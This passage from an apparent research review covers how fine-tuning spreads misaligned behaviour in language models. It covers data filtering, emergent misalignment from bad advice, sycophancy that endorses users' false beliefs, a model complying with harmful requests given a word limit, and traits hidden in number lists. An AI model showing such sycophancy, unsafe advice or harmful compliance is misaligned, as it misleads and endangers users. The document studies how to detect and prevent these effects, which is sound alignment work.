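The next test used 1,000 ordinary UltraChat conversations that had passed OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data. The system removed 244. For comparison, Chen and colleagues removed 244 at random instead. The table shows how many percentage points fine-tuning added to the rate of bad multiple-choice answers, averaged over 15 failure modes.

| Model | No filtering | Filtered by forecast | Same number removed at random |
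|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less |

Filtering clearly helped only the smallest model. For GPT-4.1, deleting conversations at random worked better than filtering, and it did so again when the forecaster made a second selection. There was little misalignment to remove. When Chen and colleagues replaced 10% of the conversations with sycophantic business advice, filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26% in Qwen3.5-4B and 59% in Nemotron.

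They then audited the GPT-4.1 versions with Petri, a tool from Anthropic in which one model holds long conversations with another and a judge scores how concerning the second model's behavior is, from 1 to 10. Over 1,500 conversations with each version, the untrained model averaged 2.82, the one trained on unfiltered data 2.95 and the one trained on filtered data 2.91. The last two averages are too close to tell apart. In shorter conversations, of up to 10 turns, filtering showed no benefit.

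This is only weak evidence against the forecasts, because unfiltered UltraChat had barely changed GPT-4.1's behavior and no filter could have improved it much. A fairer test would audit models trained on the corrupted mixtures. But there is no good evidence yet that filtering by forecast makes a model behave better in conversation.

### Patterns that no single example shows

GPT-5's reports describe answers that are bad in themselves, but a dataset can also teach a bad habit when every answer in it is good. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several such habits in Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2 whose 940,000 fine-tuning examples are public. Developers build such collections from separate datasets with different purposes, and the datasets also differ in ways nobody intended.

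The word "elucidate", for example, appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. The trained model sometimes responds to formally worded requests with code, even when they have nothing to do with programming. Another dataset contains math problems typeset in LaTeX, and many of its answers call a Python library that Tülu 3 can't run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX markup to other math problems without changing their meaning, the model used the library 50% more often, made up the library's output, and got more answers wrong.

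The best evidence of cause and effect concerns false premises. About 250 training examples correct the premise of questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The model also learned to say, wrongly, that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues trained new models with different numbers of these examples and found that using fewer led to fewer false corrections. Adding questions of the same form about true inventions also reduced false corrections, as did removing the rest of the dataset the examples came from, about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back. All these models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

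A forecaster who reads only a sample of the training data would miss most of this. Tülu 3 learned who made it from just 220 examples, and it sometimes answers that Ai2 also made other companies' models. Someone who read 200 random examples from the full collection would have about a 5% chance of seeing even one of the 220. Seeing one wouldn't help much either, because the problem is a lack of examples about models that Ai2 did not make, rather than a flaw in the 220.

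Counting could find these patterns when people miss them by reading. Murray and colleagues have a language model list ten features of every prompt and ten of every answer. To explain a bad answer, they take the feature at fault, find the 1,000 most similar features among the training answers, and count which prompt features occur with them. For the unwanted code, "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" came up 831 times. They start from a known failure, but the list of features comes from the data alone, so a developer could look for strong associations before training. Most of these would be harmless or intended, such as the one between questions about Python and answers containing code. Nobody has shown how to predict which of the others a model will learn.

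### Tracing a behavior back to its examples

If a forecast misses something, a developer can still look for the cause after training. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes one method. During preference training, OLMo 2 7B learned to comply with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction. It always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when asked for the same message in "no more than 50 words".

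To find the cause, the researchers ran the old refusals and the new harmful answers to 150 requests of this kind through the model from before preference training. They used the average difference in activations between the two sets of answers as a direction for the behavior. They then computed the difference in activations between the preferred and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the direction. In the top pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

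Removing the top 30,000 pairs and training again reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78%, with a small loss in math performance. Goodfire estimates that the ranking costs about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having a language model read every pair, both of which worked less well at this scale. *Concept Influence* (2026) likewise finds that simple probes do about as well as its influence estimates and run more than ten times as fast.

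The ranking uses only the earlier model's activations, so a developer who suspected this failure could write some harmful answers by hand and rank the pairs before training. Goodfire did not try this, and it wouldn't have helped a developer who had no reason to think of formatting instructions.

Tracing also shows that reading has limits even when the bad examples are obvious, because which examples matter most depends partly on the model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* estimated from gradients how much each piece of bad advice contributed to emergent misalignment. For OLMo 3 7B, training on the most influential tenth of the data led to about 20 points more misalignment than training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth led to about 20 points less. When a language model scored how wrong or overconfident the advice was, its scores matched the influence ranking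 only moderately. The influence rankings also differed between models. On car advice, the rankings from most pairs of models had correlations of 0.3 to 0.6, and on career and education advice some correlations were negative, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for repeat runs of the same model.

Some behaviors may not come from particular training examples. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples from its developers' data and tried to remove habits such as bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with probes, gradients, activations and a language model, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. For nearly every habit, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contain anything like "your feelings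 are valid", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model say it less. Deleting every bold marker from the data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text.

The methods themselves worked. Rosser and Lee trained a model on a mix of 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations, and it gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the half of the data that the language model ranked worst lowered this to zero. Using a probe to rank the data instead lowered it to 2.7%, while removing a random half lowered it only to 13.9%. Refusal of harmful requests could also be removed from the ordinary data.

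Their explanation is that the model had already learned most of these habits as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any chat data brings the persona out. When they trained the model on coding problems alone, it still began presenting both sides of political questions but did not begin refusing harmful requests. This fits the account of LIMA and response tuning, in which training on poems was enough to make a model answer questions. However, the experiment was small, and only about half of the trained model's answers were usable as an assistant's, compared with 98% for the developers' version. Some of the measured change may just be the model learning to stay on task.

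If they are right, reading the training data works best for predicting behavior the model learns from particular examples, like the denial that Franklin invented the lightning rod. Someone who read only the coding problems would find nothing about politics and wrongly predict that the model's political answers would stay the same.

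## Predicting other domains from results in the training domain

Developers routinely test a newly trained model on fresh prompts from the training domain. Mukherjee and colleagues fit lines to other models' results, and developers can use these lines to predict the new model's results in other domains from that test, without examining activations or reading the data closely.

They fine-tuned five chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Falcon Mamba-7B, which works without attention. For the unsafe persona, they trained each model on bad advice about either medicine or extreme sports, and tested it on the other domain and on cooking, cybersecurity, home repair and social advice. For the sycophantic persona, they trained on either legal or medical answers that endorse a user's false belief, and tested on the other domain and on finance,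 security and sports. This gives 18 pairs of training and test domains. They varied the learning rate by a factor of a million, so some models learned almost nothing and others gave unsafe answers up to 98% of the time.

### A straight line between probits

Within each pair of domains, the two rates approximately fit the relation

probit(out-of-domain rate) = a + b × probit(in-domain rate),

where a is the intercept and b the slope. The probit of a rate is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about 2 for 97.7%. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where rates have little room to move. A straight line through ordinary percentages would eventually pass 100%, and a line through probits can't.

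Suppose the intercept is −0.3 and the slope is 0.6.

| In-domain rate | Probit | −0.3 + 0.6 × probit | Forecast out-of-domain rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.28 | −1.07 | 14% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.30 | 38% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.47 | 68% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.10 | 86% |

Mukherjee and colleagues don't derive the line, but thresholds could produce one. Suppose the model answers a prompt unsafely once the pressure from training passes that prompt's threshold, and the thresholds in each domain follow a bell curve. If a fixed share of the pressure on medical prompts also reaches home repair prompts, the probits of both unsafe-answer rates rise linearly with the pressure, and so with each other. When the thresholds vary equally in both domains, the slope is the share that carries over, like the nine tenths of the medical change that reached the finance output in the toy model.

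### The same line in image classifiers

The idea comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues' *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which studied accuracy instead of personas. They trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers. For 1,060 models trained on a standard set of small images and tested on a later set collected in a similar way, a line relating the probits of their accuracies on the two sets had an R² of 0.997. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of data moved it along the same line.

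They also proved that a line should appear in a simple case with two classes, each a round cloud of points. The new data multiplies the distance between the clouds by a factor α and their width by a factor γ. Linear classifiers' probits then lie close to a line with slope α/γ. For example, if the distance shrinks to 70% of its old value and the width stays the same, the slope is 0.7. The proof assumes that the classifier has no information about the direction of the shift. Pretraining can supply such information, and on wildlife photos the pretrained models followed a different line, which also depended on weight decay (a setting that holds weights down during training).

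For some pairs of datasets, there is no linear relation between models' accuracy on one and their accuracy on the other. When Miller and colleagues tested tumor classifiers on tissue from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with better in-domain accuracy do worse elsewhere. A developer therefore can't assume that accuracy in the training domain will predict accuracy in a new one.

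### Accuracy on an unseen model

Mukherjee and colleagues report that for 14 of the persona pairs, one line through the runs of all five models has an R² of at least 0.9, measured on the same runs they used to fit it. In a harder test, they fitted each line on four models and used it to predict the fifth model's out-of-domain rates from its in-domain rates. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. In seven of the 50 unsafe-advice tests, R² was negative, so the line predicted worse than always guessing the fifth model's average rate.

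The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both personas, so when the forecast is 68%, the actual figure could easily be 58% or 78%. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a serious problem but not to choose between two similar models. The wide range of learning rates also raises the R² values, because it is fairly easy to predict that a model which learned nothing will behave well everywhere. Outcomes would vary much less between two sensible learning rates, and the difference might be smaller than the 10-point error.

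OLMo was the clearest exception. After training on extreme sports, its slope for medical questions was 0.16, while the other four models had slopes of 0.39 to 0.66. Its real rates for cooking hardly varied, so its R² there was −6.81 even though the error was only 14 points. One possible cause is its pretraining data. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that similar lines, between a model's losses on different datasets, depend on the pretraining data and hardly at all on model size or architecture. The same pattern in persona lines would also help explain why Falcon Mamba roughly shares a line with models built quite differently, but Mukherjee and colleagues did not test whether pretraining data affects those lines.

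The rates also depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Of the same 547,156 answers about medicine and home repair, the judge labeled 25.4% unsafe under the researchers' own criteria and 4.3% misaligned under the criteria from the original work on emergent misalignment. Both sets of criteria gave approximately linear relationships, but a developer shouldn't put a rate measured with one set into a line fitted with the other.

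### Settings that move a model along the line

A developer might try to limit side effects by lowering the learning rate, training for less time or using a low LoRA rank. In these experiments, such choices mostly moved a model along its line. For Qwen2.5-14B, weight decay changed the slopes by at most 0.13, the same small limit as for LoRA. A lower learning rate reduces the total pressure but not the share that reaches other domains. The model gives unsafe advice about home repair less often mainly because it has learned to give unsafe medical advice less often. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues similarly found no learning-rate schedule that reduced misalignment at the same training loss.

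Schreiber and Goldstein had more success with insecure code. When they trained GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate, it kept 97.7% of its performance on the trained task and lost 76.5% of its misalignment. The probit scale may account for part of this, because a small drop near 100% is a large drop in probits. With a slope of 0.6, a drop in the in-domain rate from 99.9% to 97.7% would accompany a drop from 20% to about 7% in other domains. Their results for reckless medical advice look more like a line. All 12 models they trained on it became misaligned, and stopping training early never both prevented this and kept at least 90% of the trained behavior.

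Another result on insecure code is harder to reconcile with a shared line. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-32B became broadly misaligned after training with a rank-32 LoRA, but not after training all the weights on the same data. If both versions learned to write insecure code equally well, they can't lie on the same line.

Limiting how much training changes a model can make it much more likely to pick up a trait hidden in number lists. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that loved cats. Students named the cat as their favorite animal 3% of the time when all their weights were trained, and 87% of the time when trained with a rank-1 LoRA. With the learning rate tuned separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily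 as the rank increased. This contradicts Nief and colleagues' finding that transfer peaks at intermediate ranks. It also undermines their conclusion that LoRA itself is responsible, because penalizing large weight changes and adding more number lists each strengthened transfer at high ranks. Feng and colleagues suspect that all these constraints favor simple solutions, and that a general fondness for cats is a simpler way to fit the lists than many separate adjustments to digits.

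### Training only the later layers

Sometimes a developer wants a model to learn a narrow behavior without changing how it behaves in other domains. Schreiber and Goldstein give the example of a model that writes convincing bad medical advice for testing students but remains honest when it grades their answers. To get closer to this, a developer has to change the relationship between results in the training domain and results in other domains. Mukherjee and colleagues did this for unsafe advice by training three consecutive layers and freezing all the others.

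For models trained on medical advice and tested on home repair, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. Training the last three gave the lower slope in all ten unsafe pairs, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. In Qwen2.5-14B, the slopes for the last three layers were typically 0.28 lower than for training every layer, about twice the largest effect of LoRA or weight decay. Training the first three layers sometimes spread the behavior more than training the whole model. When OLMo was trained on medicine and tested on extreme sports, the slope was 1.15 for the first three layers, 0.82 for all of them and 0.69 for the last three.

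A lower slope does not always mean less spread. If both home repair lines had an intercept of −0.3, the lower slope would reduce the forecast from 69% to 57% at an in-domain rate of 90%, but raise it from 13% to 22% at a rate of 10%. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of runs whose in-domain rates were within two points. Across 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers reduced unsafe answers in other domains by a median of 2 points. Where both in-domain rates were at least 50%, the median reduction was 28 points, and training the last layers gave fewer unsafe answers in 94% of comparisons. The benefit is therefore large for a model that has learned the behavior well, although about three quarters of the 1,450 comparisons come from Qwen2.5-14B.

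One drawback of the method is that the lines fit less well when only three layers change, with an R² of at least 0.9 in 17 of 28 fits, so the developer's forecasts are somewhat less accurate. Another is that useful skills may also spread less. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on passages from other sources and in other languages. Training later layers again gave lower slopes.

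Whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained, the models were about as sycophantic in new domains as in the training domain. They suggest that sycophancy generalizes more easily than unsafe advice. The form of the prompts could also explain this. In the examples they print from both training domains, the user gives a name and then states a false belief. If the test prompts follow the same pattern, a question about finance differs from the training data mainly in topic.

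### Steering and training disagree about depth

One possible explanation for the effect of depth is that early layers contain general features, such as recklessness, that affect every topic, while late layers contain features for particular kinds of answer. Steering can test this because it acts on one layer at a time. Mukherjee and colleagues took a steering vector for unsafe answers from a Qwen2.5-14B model trained on bad medical advice and added it to the original model at different layers and strengths.

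Steering produced the most unsafe answers at the middle layers and often very few at the early and late ones. The slopes between domains did not rise or fall consistently with depth, though they were noisy where unsafe answers were rare. But in training, the slope fell almost steadily from the first layers to the last. A developer who wants the behavior to stay narrow therefore can't choose which layers to train by finding where a persona vector has the strongest effect.

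*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a similar mismatch. Removing the persona directions from the model's activations during training had prevented misalignment. When Nadaf instead removed them from the weight gradients, the misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% when they were left in. The directions that represent a persona in the activations may not be the ones along which training changes the weights, so knowing the first does not reliably predict the second.

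The location of features is still relevant. The 20 features that Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked were all at layer 20 of a 32-layer model, and blocking them changed the relation between the two rates, as training only later layers does. But they first had to train a misaligned model to find those features.

### What a developer needs for a forecast

The forecast is grade 3 because it needs the trained model's in-domain rate, and each pair of domains needs its own line. A line from medicine to home repair can't be used for cooking, or for a model trained on home repair and tested on medicine. Training only the later layers also requires a separate line. Every training set in these experiments contained only answers that show the persona, so it is unclear whether the lines would hold for data that mixes good and bad advice. Inoculation prompts would probably change the lines.

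In principle, a developer could use the method to forecast before training by first predicting the in-domain rate from past runs. This would make the method grade 2, but the errors of the two predictions would combine. Mukherjee and colleagues did not try this.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) estimates accuracy on new data without needing the right answers, based on how often several fine-tuned models agree with each other. The method still requires running the models on the new data, and it predicts accuracy rather than personas.

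Prediction saves little work for the domains in these experiments, because testing a model on home repair took 396 prompts, far less work than training several other models to fit the line. The calibration is mainly useful to a developer who trains many models on the same data, or who wants to know before a long search whether adjusting the learning rate is likely to make the behavior narrower.
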